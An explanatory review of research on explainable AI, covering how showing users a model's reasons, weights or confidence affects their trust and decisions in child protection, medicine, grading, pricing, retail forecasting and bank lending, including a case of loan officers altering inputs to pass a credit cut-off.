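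Reasons for individual scores matter most at this point. If the display shows that a father's criminal record raised the score, a screener who knows he is in jail can discount the record at once. Without reasons, she has to guess why the score is high or run the tool again without him. One Allegheny screener asked for a note that "these are the top three things influencing the score". Such a note would plausibly help, but this is unproven. Zytek and colleagues did not see their screeners use the explanations to correct the model's mistakes. When the screeners thought a score was wrong, they tended to dismiss it altogether.

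### What designers hear from users

Child protection is an unusual field, so people elsewhere may ask for different things. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up nine kinds of question that people might ask about an AI system and discussed them with 20 designers at IBM, who worked on products for doctors, sales staff and others. Four kinds concern the data the system learned from, its output, its performance and its overall logic. The other five concern a single result: why the system gave it, why it did not give another, what would happen if an input changed, what would have to change to get a different result, and what could change without affecting it.

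The questions about output and performance match the need to know what a score predicts and how far to rely on it. The questions about data go beyond what the screeners raised. According to the designers, users want to know how large the sample was, whether important groups were missing from it and whether it was out of date. The age of the data would be a fair question in Colorado too, where a model trained on reports from 2010 to 2014 was scoring children in 2022. To know how far to rely on a score, users therefore also need to know when and where someone last checked it.

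Questions about how changing an input would change the score suit a refused loan applicant better than a screener. The screeners in Larimer County worried that the sandbox might seem to recommend changes in a family's life. The model was based only on which facts tend to occur together with removal, so it could not predict what would happen if somebody changed one of them.

None of the nine kinds deals specifically with what to do when the user and the system disagree. But the designers said that surprising or unwelcome results are among the main reasons people want an explanation, and one described users who were unsure what to do with the output at all. Some designers also worried about showing too much, because explanations could expose reasoning that certain users found wrong or outdated, and a product could become a "victim of trying to be too transparent". This is second-hand evidence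 from a single company, but it matches what the analytics lead at the tax agency told Veale.

### A hospital alarm that gives no reasons

Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, is a harder test because its users cannot get reasons from the model. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill quickly, and doctors often disagree about who has it. Every hour, a neural network estimates each patient's risk of developing it. When the risk is above 60 percent, a specially trained nurse phones the emergency department doctor, who decides whether to treat the patient.

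*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team built the system and persuaded staff to use it. The paper argues that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, as long as they know how often the results are wrong. The team therefore did not try to explain the network's scores, and instead worked with clinicians to write a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based partly on drug labels.

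The sheet provides most of the information that the child-protection workers lacked. It defines the outcome as meeting the criteria for sepsis within the next four hours and gives the results and dates of two accuracy tests. It warns staff not to use the model in intensive care, where nobody has tested it, and notes that it may be less accurate for patients who have sepsis more than once during a long stay. It states that the model gives no reasons for its scores, and tells staff to combine the score with other clinical information and a physical examination. It also lists grounds for switching the model off.

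Even so, the demand for reasons remained. The nurses soon got into the habit of opening a patient's medical record before they phoned, a step nobody had planned, because they expected the doctor to ask questions. Sendak and colleagues concluded that a clinical decision needs an explanation even though a score does not, and that getting from a score to a decision takes considerable work. In this hospital the nurses did that work. A child-protection team with five minutes for a case has less time for it, which is an argument for putting a few reasons on the screen.

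The people who built Sepsis Watch wrote this account, and it contains no results for patients. It is evidence that staff accepted a system that gave no reasons, but not that they used it well. Hospital staff could also check an alert much sooner than a call screener can check a risk score. At the 60 percent threshold, only about one alert in five was correct, but a doctor could examine the patient straight away, and nurses could learn within hours which alerts had been false. The builders believe that staff trusted the system too much at first and corrected this with experience. A call screener who dismisses a report may never hear of the family again, and would have to wait up to two years to find out whether the score was right. The agency has to tell her how reliable the score is because she can't learn this from experience.

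## When does showing how a model works lower trust in it?

Clients of one tax agency lost faith in a model when they saw that it left out their favourite indicator, and screeners in Larimer County doubted their model because some of its inputs made no sense to them. But other people trust a tool more once they see how it works. The best-known explanation is that people compare what they learn about a tool with what they expected.

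A loan officer who assumed that the invented bank's score counted years of employment may trust it less once she sees that the formula leaves them out, even though the scores are as accurate as before. A refused applicant who expected to be approved already suspects a mistake or prejudice, and may regain some confidence when she learns that the bank counted €8,000 of debt. Researchers call the gap between the result someone expected and the one she got an "expectation violation".

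### Grades lower than students expected

The idea of testing this came from a university class in which some teaching assistants marked more harshly than others. Students with harsh markers complained, but calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically. They became upset again when the instructor showed them the original and adjusted grades.

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested this with 103 people taking an online course. They each wrote an essay, graded it themselves and received a grade from fellow students, which an algorithm had adjusted for harsh, generous or unreliable markers. Kizilcec randomly assigned 39 people to see only the final grade, 34 to also read a short paragraph on how the adjustment worked, and 30 to see the grade, the paragraph, the individual grades from their peers and the adjustments. Everyone then answered four questions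 about whether they understood the grading, whether it was fair and accurate, and whether they trusted their peers. The average of their answers gave a trust score from 0 to 6.

| What students saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and procedure | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, procedure and peer grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

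"Lower than expected" means more than two points below the grade students had given themselves. Among students who saw only their final grade, those who got a lower grade than expected trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others. This gap disappeared among students who read about the procedure, but returned among those who also saw the peer grades. Across all students, the amount of information made no significant difference to trust (p = 0.42), so a study that ignored expectations would have missed this pattern.

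Kizilcec offers two possible reasons why the extra detail lowered trust. It may have confused people, since those who saw everything reported understanding the grading less well than those who read only the paragraph. Or it may have drawn their attention away from the fair procedure and back to the disappointing grade.

The groups were small, and Kizilcec compared disappointed and satisfied students at each level of information but did not directly test the rise from 3.02 to 3.72. Kizilcec also could not assign disappointment at random, so students who overrate their essays may differ from the rest in other ways. The paragraph also presented the adjustment as a correction for bias, which may have reassured people more than the description of the method did.

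### A meter for emotions

*I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studied people using the E-meter, a tool in which the user writes at least 100 words about an emotional experience and a gauge shows how positive or negative the model rates the text. The model is a weighted sum like the loan score, with 600 common words as its inputs. One version showed only the gauge. The other also coloured each word from green to red according to its weight.

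Twelve students tried the E-meter and talked through their reactions. One, who had seen only the gauge, assumed that it calculated the ratio of positive to negative words. The colours didn't fit this theory, because a strongly negative word such as "angry" can outweigh several mildly positive ones. The student's remark that the theory was "falling apart" gave the paper its title. Another student had called the gauge untrustworthy but was reassured by the colours. That student even excused the E-meter for treating a friend's arrest as good news, because the text contained the words "best friend".

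Springer and Whittaker then randomly gave 41 online workers one version or the other and asked how accurate it was, which is close to asking about trust but not the same. Among people who saw only the gauge, ratings tended to be lower the further the gauge was from their own view of their text (a correlation of −0.90). Among those who also saw coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18.

According to the fitted equation, when the gauge matched people's view exactly, they would rate its accuracy at about 7.0 out of 7 without the colours and 5.6 with them. When it was three points off on a seven-point scale, they would rate it about 1.8 without the colours and 3.5 with them. The colours raise the rating once the gauge is more than about 1.3 points off. The paper seems to have swapped two coefficients in its table, but correcting this only moves the threshold to about 1.6 points.

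*What Are You Hiding?* (2018), a shorter paper by the same researchers, covers the same 41 people, so it doesn't count as a second confirmation. It draws a bolder conclusion, that transparency might harm the reputation of an accurate tool and protect that of an inaccurate one. This is a guess, because Springer and Whittaker had tested only one model. They also suggest that a system could try to detect when a result has surprised its user, and explain itself only then.

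### Explaining a little at a time

Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018) reports another experiment, in which 74 people used both versions of the E-meter. Beforehand, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, half preferred that version and half the plain gauge, and they trusted the two about equally. Thirteen people found the colours distracting. One remained bothered that the model had marked "isolated", the most negative word in the text, as unimportant.

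The researchers propose progressive disclosure, an old principle of interface design in which software hides advanced features until the user asks for them. The E-meter would start with only the gauge and a button for asking how it calculated the rating. The first press would bring up a sentence about adding up the weights of words, the second would show the few most influential words, and further presses would reveal the rest and the source of the data. A bank could similarly give an applicant the decision, then the main reason, and finally the formula.

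Springer and Whittaker did not test this design. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study, some heart specialists and their colleagues asked for something like it. One wanted a list of the main factors to "pop up by default", with what-if examples a click away. The interviews show what busy professionals would like, but not whether they would trust the right tools as a result. Another drawback is that people who never press the button will not see the model's errors, although Springer and Whittaker considered hiding possible errors at first part of the design's appeal.

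### Larger experiments found little change

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy and knew that the forecasting model was off by 80 bikes on average. Some saw graphs of how each input, such as temperature or time of day, affected the model's forecast. The researchers also varied whether participants could change the forecasts.

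Of the 180 people who had to choose between using the model and forecasting alone, 63.9 percent of those who had seen the graphs chose the model, against 60.2 percent of those who had not (p = 0.72). Being able to adjust the forecasts mattered much more, as 73.9 percent chose the model when they could change each forecast by up to 50 bikes, compared with 51.1 percent when they had to accept the forecasts unchanged (p = 0.003). The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect of transparency, which could have been anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18.

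*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) had many more participants, 1,511 across two experiments. People predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their own. Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who starts at 40 percent, sees the model predict 80 percent and moves to 60 percent has moved half the distance and scores 0.5.

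Explanations raised this measure by 0.09 to 0.15 standard deviations, and only one of the four comparisons was statistically significant. Telling people after each prediction whether the couple had wanted a second date raised it by about 0.3 standard deviations, even though this feedback doesn't explain how the model works. But when people had followed the model and then learned that their own first guess was better, they trusted the model less in later rounds.

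Neither experiment was well suited to testing whether expectations matter, so these results don't contradict that idea. Bohlen and colleagues showed people the graphs before any forecast that could surprise them, and few people have firm ideas about bicycle hire. Ahn and colleagues left out cases in which a person's first guess was within 15 points of the model's, because those guesses had little room to move. They could therefore have missed a loss of trust among people who already agreed with the model. They did include people who disagreed with it, and an explanation should have won those people over, but the gain was small and unreliable. In the E-meter and grading experiments, by contrast, the results concerned participants' own feelings and work, so participants had firm expectations and more reason to care.

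### Professionals with their own methods

Professionals usually have their own way of doing a job before a model arrives, so an explanation of the model is more likely to conflict with it. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation showing which parts of earlier images the model had found similar.

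After seeing the explanations, the ten clinicians agreed less with "I trust the algorithm" (down from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5) and more with "I distrust the algorithm" (up from 2.5 to 3.1). Neither change was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with such a small sample. Their estimates moved slightly closer to the model's, though this change was not significant either, so their reported trust may be a poor guide to their behavior.

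Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model on 49 percent of images without explanations and 98 percent with them, while another dropped from 97 to 69 percent. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that some lost trust because the explanations didn't match how they judged age by eye. The model alone was off by 9.4 days on average and the clinicians alone by 23.5, so losing trust in the model generally would have been a mistake in this task.

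Other studies of clinicians are more favourable to explanations. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, three kinds of explanation all increased trust in a model that predicted which patients would deteriorate. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) reports that clinicians were more willing to accept a model's advice when given an explanation in clinical terms than when given the result alone or the result with SHAP, the method behind the Larimer screeners' bars. But *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) found no significant difference in reported trust between three forms of support (p = 0.187). It tested models that reach a result through features people can name.

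How well an explanation fits the user's own reasoning seems a likelier reason for these conflicts than expertise or the amount of detail. Expertise alone can't account for them, since clinicians reacted well in some studies and badly in others. The amount of detail can't either, because Kizilcec's fullest version also added a different kind of information, the individual grades. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians wanted explanations that matched how they already thought about a case, though four also saw value in a plausible one that could challenge their view. Nobody has yet tested the effect of fit properly by giving professionals equally accurate explanations that differ only in how well they match the professionals' reasoning.

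### Trust the tool has not earned

A designer who wants explanations to fit the user may be tempted to choose whatever sounds right to them. In Kizilcec's study, disappointed students read that the adjustment used an "expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". Few of them probably knew what that meant. Earlier research had found that such methods made peer grades about 30 percent more accurate, so the students' trust may have been deserved, but the paragraph would have reassured them just as much if the method had been poor.

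Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied 28 clinicians who diagnosed breast ultrasound images with a model that was 81 percent accurate. When the model gave a high confidence score, clinicians trusted it more but also relied on it too much, and their diagnoses became less accurate. A confidence score discloses something about an output, though not how the model works, and people easily mistake it for a guarantee.

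In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, clinicians who saw explanations agreed with the model 86 percent of the time, and the researchers warn that they may have relied on it too much. High agreement alone doesn't show this, because agreeing is reasonable if the model is usually right. DHInsights, a health technology news site, describes a *Nature Medicine* study with a stronger design, in which family doctors and lay people judged images of skin lesions with or without explanations. The explanations were very persuasive and in some situations did more harm than good.

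Hiding how a model works can also create undeserved trust. Of the people who preferred the plain E-meter, 24 percent said that it took the context of their writing into account. Both versions used the same model, which looked only at single words, and the colours would have corrected this mistaken belief.

### Can transparency be manipulative?

An organisation that knows which explanation will make people trust its tool may choose that one whether or not it helps them understand the tool. The philosopher Wang has argued that transparency can manipulate people even when everything disclosed is true. Wang's example is the FICO score, which more than 90 percent of American lenders use. Wang argues that once people know that paying bills on time raises their score, they come to see it as what responsible people do and stop asking whether the system is fair. Wang calls this manipulation because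 it exploits people's weaknesses for the lenders' benefit.

Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, agrees that transparency can be manipulative but rejects this explanation. Klenk sees no good reason to treat the ordinary human tendency to follow norms as a weakness. If the credit system is unfair, it was unfair before anyone described it, and there is no evidence that people would have overthrown it if no one had. Exploiting a weakness also isn't always manipulation. A manager who openly threatens to ruin an employee's career exploits a weakness, but this is coercion.

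Klenk instead argues that people manipulate others when they try to influence them and choose their method without caring whether it reveals good reasons. A company that explains its algorithm because it sincerely believes in openness can still manipulate people in this sense. It does so if it chooses a video over a text because the video will make the company popular, rather than because people learn more from videos, even if every word in the video is true.

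This test applies to progressive disclosure. A bank that starts with a short explanation is treating applicants properly if it does so because they understand it better, but manipulating them if it does so because they will then overlook the model's errors. The screens may be identical in both cases. Klenk suggests telling them apart by looking at which other methods were available and which one the organisation picked. If the bank tested two explanations and chose the one that made applicants happier over the one that helped more of them spot mistakes in their records, that would be good evidence of indifference.

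The weakness of this view is that it depends so heavily on motive. Klenk counts disclosure as potentially manipulative when a company chooses its method merely to satisfy a regulator, even if the applicant learns what she needs from it. An honest explanation that leaves her with a false belief is not manipulative by this test. The test is therefore more useful for judging the organisation's conduct than the explanation itself, and an applicant or regulator has to ask separately whether the explanation is accurate and whether people can use it.

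### When people are right to lose trust

The E-meter was a mediocre model, so a fall in trust does not show that transparency failed. It explained only a quarter of the variation in people's moods and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average. Users who gave it top marks because it had been right about one text were overconfident, and those who dismissed it completely after one bad miss were too harsh. The coloured words moved both groups towards a middling level of trust, which was roughly what the model deserved.

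A loss of trust is justified when what people discover about the model leads to errors. One user wrote "I was not thrilled" and saw the E-meter treat "thrilled" as very positive. The user was right to trust the model less, because it can't handle the word "not" and will repeat this mistake. Several students were just as puzzled that the word "I" counted as slightly negative, but that weight was sound because earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" with low mood. Both discoveries look equally odd on the screen, so users need evidence of how the model performs on such cases to tell them apart.

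Even a real fault may justify only a limited loss of trust. A loan officer who knows that a model's score doesn't account for a job the applicant starts next week can still use it for other applicants. She should also compare the model with her own unaided judgement, since it may do better despite the flaw.

People can also object to an input that improves accuracy. If a postcode predicts default mainly because it stands in for ethnicity, a loan officer may rightly think that the bank shouldn't use the model, however well it performs. Showing her more accuracy figures would not address her objection, because she doesn't dispute the model's accuracy.

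To find out whether disclosure lowers trust more in bad models than in good ones, researchers would have to show people how both kinds work and compare the changes in trust. Kizilcec, Springer and Whittaker, Bohlen and colleagues, Ahn and colleagues, and Nicolson and colleagues all used a single model in each experiment, so their results can't answer this question.

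## Does seeing a model's workings lead to better decisions?

An organisation that explains its model to staff usually wants them to make better decisions, not just to think well of the model. But an explanation can improve their opinion of the model without improving their decisions, because it may persuade them to follow the model whether it is right or wrong.

### More agreement, same accuracy

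Suppose the invented bank's model recommends approving or refusing each of 100 applicants and is right about 80 of them. A loan officer sees only the recommendation and makes the final decision. She follows the model for 64 of the 80 applicants it is right about and 8 of the 20 it is wrong about. She rejects the other 12 wrong recommendations, and because there are only two options, those decisions are right. In total she gets 64 + 12 = 76 right. The other rows show what might happen if the bank also gave her reasons for each recommendation.

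| What the officer sees | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 64 | 8 | 76 |
| Persuasive reasons | 68 | 12 | 76 |
| Very persuasive reasons | 68 | 16 | 72 |
| Reasons that expose errors | 68 | 4 | 84 |

With persuasive reasons, she agrees with the model 80 times instead of 72 and would probably say she trusts it more, but her decisions are no better, and very persuasive reasons make them worse. With reasons that expose errors, she agrees with the model as often as she did at the start but gets eight more decisions right. A researcher who measured only trust or agreement would miss this improvement.

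Persuasion alone can help an officer who underrates a good model, since she would get 80 decisions right by following every recommendation. But she can't do better than the model that way, and she may do real damage if its 20 errors include the largest loans.

*AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 experiment on tutoring decisions, found results close to those in the second and third rows. The AI alone was right 80 percent of the time. Written reasoning made people less likely to reject the AI's suggestions, both correct and incorrect. Under most conditions, people working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone.

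An explanation can also both help and harm the same person's decisions. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help and showed some of them which inputs its advice was based on. The explanations directly reduced how often people gave up a correct answer for a wrong one. But they also led people to see the AI as more competent and more responsible for the result, and people with these attitudes gave up correct answers more often. This second effect is less certain because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

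### Pricing apartments with a visible model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how seeing a model's weights affects people, using four experiments with a total of 3,800 online workers. They registered their hypotheses in advance so they could not choose them to suit the results.

Participants estimated the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a weighted sum like the loan score. Some had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Others had one with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Within each group, some people saw the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only the predicted price. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded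 prediction for all but one apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group with no model. All participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price.

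People who saw the two-input model's weights were the best at guessing its output (p < 0.001), so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-input model without seeing its weights (p = 0.5). They reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment. Everyone with a model did better on these apartments than the comparison group, but even those who saw the weights would have done better still by copying the model's predictions.

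### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers had made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. At $350,000 per bathroom, the two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the model's prediction, which is far too much for such a small apartment. People who could see the weights could have worked this out, but their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who could not see the weights (p = 0.003).

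The evidence is less clear for the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the weights gave estimates further from the actual selling price, but the groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's.

The researchers ran a second experiment with 750 people, dividing the prices by ten in case Manhattan prices had confused people in the first. The results were much the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's output, strayed furthest from its good predictions and made the largest errors on ordinary apartments. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

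In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew a model existed, then revised their estimates. Again, people who used the visible two-input model did not move further towards its predictions than people who used the hidden eight-input one (p = 0.2). But this time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the difference. The weights might have distracted people from the odd layout, which they were more likely to notice if they had to price the apartment themselves first. Or the guessing step in the earlier experiments might have misled people who understood the model, because they had already worked out its inflated price and then stayed close to it.

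The fourth experiment, with 800 people, left out the guessing step. People who saw the weights still corrected the model less, so that step can't be the whole explanation. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw a red notice that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The notice led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, the visible weights no longer made a significant difference.

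This result supports the idea that the weights distracted people but does not prove it, because the notice also asked people to take the layout into account. That would have helped someone who had noticed the third bathroom but accepted the model's price for it. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-input model's weights made guesses closer to its predictions before seeing those predictions. They had apparently learned the model's rule, and may have learned its faults too.

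The participants were lay people who earned a flat fee regardless of accuracy, and an estate agent with money at stake might have been more careful. The results also concern people who use a model one case at a time. The researchers found the bathroom problem by looking at the weights, and chose the unusual apartments to exploit it. An auditor can do the same before anyone uses a model, even if the weights would distract someone using it to price an apartment.

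### Stock recommendations at a fashion company

In the apartment experiments, seeing how a model works made people too slow to correct it, but employees of a large fashion company too often corrected a model they understood. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at the company with allocators, who decide how many of each product to send to each store, and reported it in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in an article for MIT's business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*.

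For half the decisions, allocators received a recommendation based on a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, it came from a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays, and was much harder to follow. Allocators accepted this model's recommendations more often. According to Brown, when the two models performed about equally well, overruling the simple one led to more products running out, fewer sales and less revenue.

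To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of them allocators. When the simple model recommended something surprising, allocators tried to work out what had gone wrong. They came up with a story connecting past sales to the recommendation and overruled the model because of it. For example, an allocator might decide that one freak week had inflated the figure for a handbag, and send fewer. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting", rejecting a recommendation because you think you understand a complex process better than you do. Allocators had much less to troubleshoot in the opaque model.

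But allocators also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, and the researchers think this reassured them. Allocators might have overruled the simple model less if their colleagues had helped to build it too. The two models also had different inputs, whereas the apartment experiments changed only the presentation. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the difference came from being able to see how the model worked.

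Overruling a model is sometimes the right decision. A forecast that averages the last three weeks' sales doesn't account for a holiday next week, so an allocator who knows about the holiday is right to adjust it. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops. When merchants could override the forecasts that fed an inventory algorithm, profits were on average 4.92 percent higher than under full automation. The experiment didn't test the effect of seeing the model, but it suggests that an organisation should check whether its staff's corrections help before discouraging them.

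### Practitioners who settle for a plausible answer

People who know machine learning can also misread explanations. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model trained on it. A control group had no special tools. Other groups had either charts of how the inputs affected the predictions or interactive tools from Google and Microsoft for exploring the model. Those with the charts spent about a fifth as much time as the control group, and their answers were 17 percent less accurate.

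The paper illustrates the problem using a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The model predicts that a 37-year-old in first class survived, and the user has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. A much cheaper ticket or a larger family would reverse it, but raising the passenger's age to 70 would not for someone in first class, even though older passengers were less likely to survive. A user who looks only at the chart for age therefore gives a plausible but wrong answer.

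Kaur and colleagues attribute such mistakes to "satisficing", or settling for the first option that seems good enough. People who used interactive tools also gave inaccurate answers and found the work more demanding, though the researchers had hoped these tools would make them think harder. Experience with machine learning did not seem to prevent mistakes, but people who were less confident and more sceptical tended to answer more accurately.

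The experiment measured how well practitioners understood a model and did not test the decisions they made with it. But practitioners like these often judge whether a model is fit for others to use. If a chart leads them to stop checking too early, they could miss a fault that then affects every loan officer who relies on the score.

### What the studies show together

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies of tasks with a right and a wrong answer. Across 7,706 participants, people who got an AI's advice with an explanation performed 0.09 standard deviations better than people who got the advice alone. If people's accuracy typically varied by ten percentage points, this would be a gain of less than one point.

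Even this estimate may be too high. In the studies with the soundest methods, the gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant, while in those with a high risk of bias it was 0.28. People who had both advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, so the advice itself seems to provide most of the benefit. This fits the Colorado child-protection trial, in which scores without reasons seem to have improved decisions. Haag also found no clear difference between lists of influential inputs, similar past cases and descriptions of what would change the result.

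Average accuracy can rise even when some people do worse. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists who diagnosed skin lesions both with an AI's prediction alone and with the prediction plus an explanation. With explanations, their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless lesions, was 82.7 percent, up from 79.9 percent (p = 0.013). But only 34 dermatologists improved, while 22 stayed the same and 20, about a quarter, got worse.

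The evidence from medical imaging as a whole looks more encouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found that 23 of 34 studies reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. This count is a poor guide to the size of the benefit, and it does not always separate the effect of the explanation from that of the AI's advice. In one of the studies that reported an improvement, performance in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5 to 88.5 percent with AI assistance that included explanations, but the assistance might have achieved much of this gain without them.

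The newest evidence has the same problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text or images, and combine their results. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

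Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over unaided people in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This seems more favorable to explanations than Haag's result, but it compares different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded simple predictive models, so their result applies more to chatbots than to risk scores.

### When explanations help

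The results may be mixed partly because most experiments never tell people whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team, comparing people working with AI against the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback on outcomes, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse. With both explanations and feedback, it did 0.30 better, though the plausible range, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

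The idea makes sense, because people who learn the outcomes can find out which kinds of explanation tend to accompany bad advice. But only 24 of the results came from people who had both explanations and feedback, and none of the 74 studies randomly assigned feedback.

Feedback also has to include cases where the model fails. Participants in the first apartment experiment learned the real prices of ten apartments during practice, but all ten were ordinary. The practice could only teach them that the model was usually good, and did not prepare them for the apartment with three bathrooms.

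Like a call screener, a loan officer gets feedback late or not at all, so an explanation is useful to her only if it contains something she can check on the day she decides. If it lists the €8,000 of debt counted in the score, she can compare that figure with the applicant's receipt for the car loan. She has nothing to compare with a rule that each €1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points.

Text and images often allow this kind of check, because the evidence is in front of the user. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes an experiment in which people tried to detect deceptive texts with an AI's help. All three kinds of explanation improved their accuracy. The paper estimates that ideal use of the explanations could have raised accuracy by roughly 10 percent in that experiment and 15 percent in another on judging the sentiment of reviews, mostly by drawing out information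 in the texts.

Telling people how reliable the model is in the case at hand can also help. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), participants without an AI classified 78 percent of cases correctly. Those who saw the AI's decision, with or without its overall accuracy of 80 percent, did slightly better, but the gain was not significant. Those who also saw how confident the AI was in each decision reached 82.5 percent, a significant improvement over having no AI. Unlike an overall accuracy figure, confidence scores can help people identify which answers to doubt, provided that the scores are lower when the AI is wrong. But in the breast ultrasound study by Rezaeian and colleagues, high confidence scores led clinicians to rely on the AI too much.

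Finally, users need to know where their own judgement is better than the model's. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which experts could either make each prediction themselves or hand it over to an AI. Experts who received an explanation of the AI's overall logic before they started became better at judging their own ability to do the task, which they had to do when deciding what to hand over. Larimer County's screeners also thought an overview like this might be useful before starting work.

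## When have staff changed the data to get the result they wanted?

In most experiments on explanations, people who disagreed with a model could only accept its advice or ignore it. Many workers can also change the data, because they enter it themselves. School districts feared that staff would do this to get the result they wanted, but had not seen it happen. Researchers have documented it among loan officers at a European bank, caseworkers in American foster care and local officials in Colombia.

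### Five attempts at one loan

*Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studies a major European bank that granted consumer loans based only on "hard information", meaning facts that staff can record and, in principle, check. The bank rated each customer from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) by combining five scores: one from the credit bureau SCHUFA, one for characteristics such as age and sex, one for account history, one for earlier loans, and a financial score calculated from income, costs, assets and liabilities.

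If the rating was worse than the cut-off, the system rejected the application and the officer could not override it. But the officer could change an entry and ask for a new rating as often as she liked, and one application went through 69 attempts.

The paper reproduces the record of a €4,000 loan from the afternoon of 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11:

| Time | Monthly income (€) | Liabilities (€) | Rating | What happened |
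|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4:03:24 | 1,900 | 23,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
| 4:14:28 | 1,950 | 23,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
| 4:15:00 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Officer rejected it by hand |
| 4:15:31 | 1,950 | 19,000 | 12 | System rejected it |
| 4:16:23 | 1,950 | 10,000 | 11 | Loan went through |

Adding €50 to the customer's income did not get the application approved, but cutting the debts by €13,000, to €10,000, did. The officer then stopped the application, entered debts of €19,000, got another rejection and went back to €10,000. Perhaps €19,000 was the true figure, or the officer was looking for the smallest change that would work. Berg and colleagues point out that, either way, the final €10,000 was not the correction of a mistake. The last four attempts took less than two minutes.

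The bank's pay scheme encouraged this. Officers could earn a bonus of up to 25 percent of their salary. The bonus depended on how much they lent and on what terms, but not on whether customers repaid. A successful application earned an officer about 20 times as much as a one-notch improvement in the rating, so getting over the cut-off mattered most. The bank also ranked officers against each other at least once a week.

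Officers faced little risk of being caught. The bank checked the paperwork for a random sample of loans, but only afterwards. Its official records kept only the last attempt, so anyone who looked up the €4,000 loan would have found a customer with €10,000 of debts and an acceptable rating. One risk-management system stored every attempt, but officers generally did not know this, and the bank had rarely used the data.

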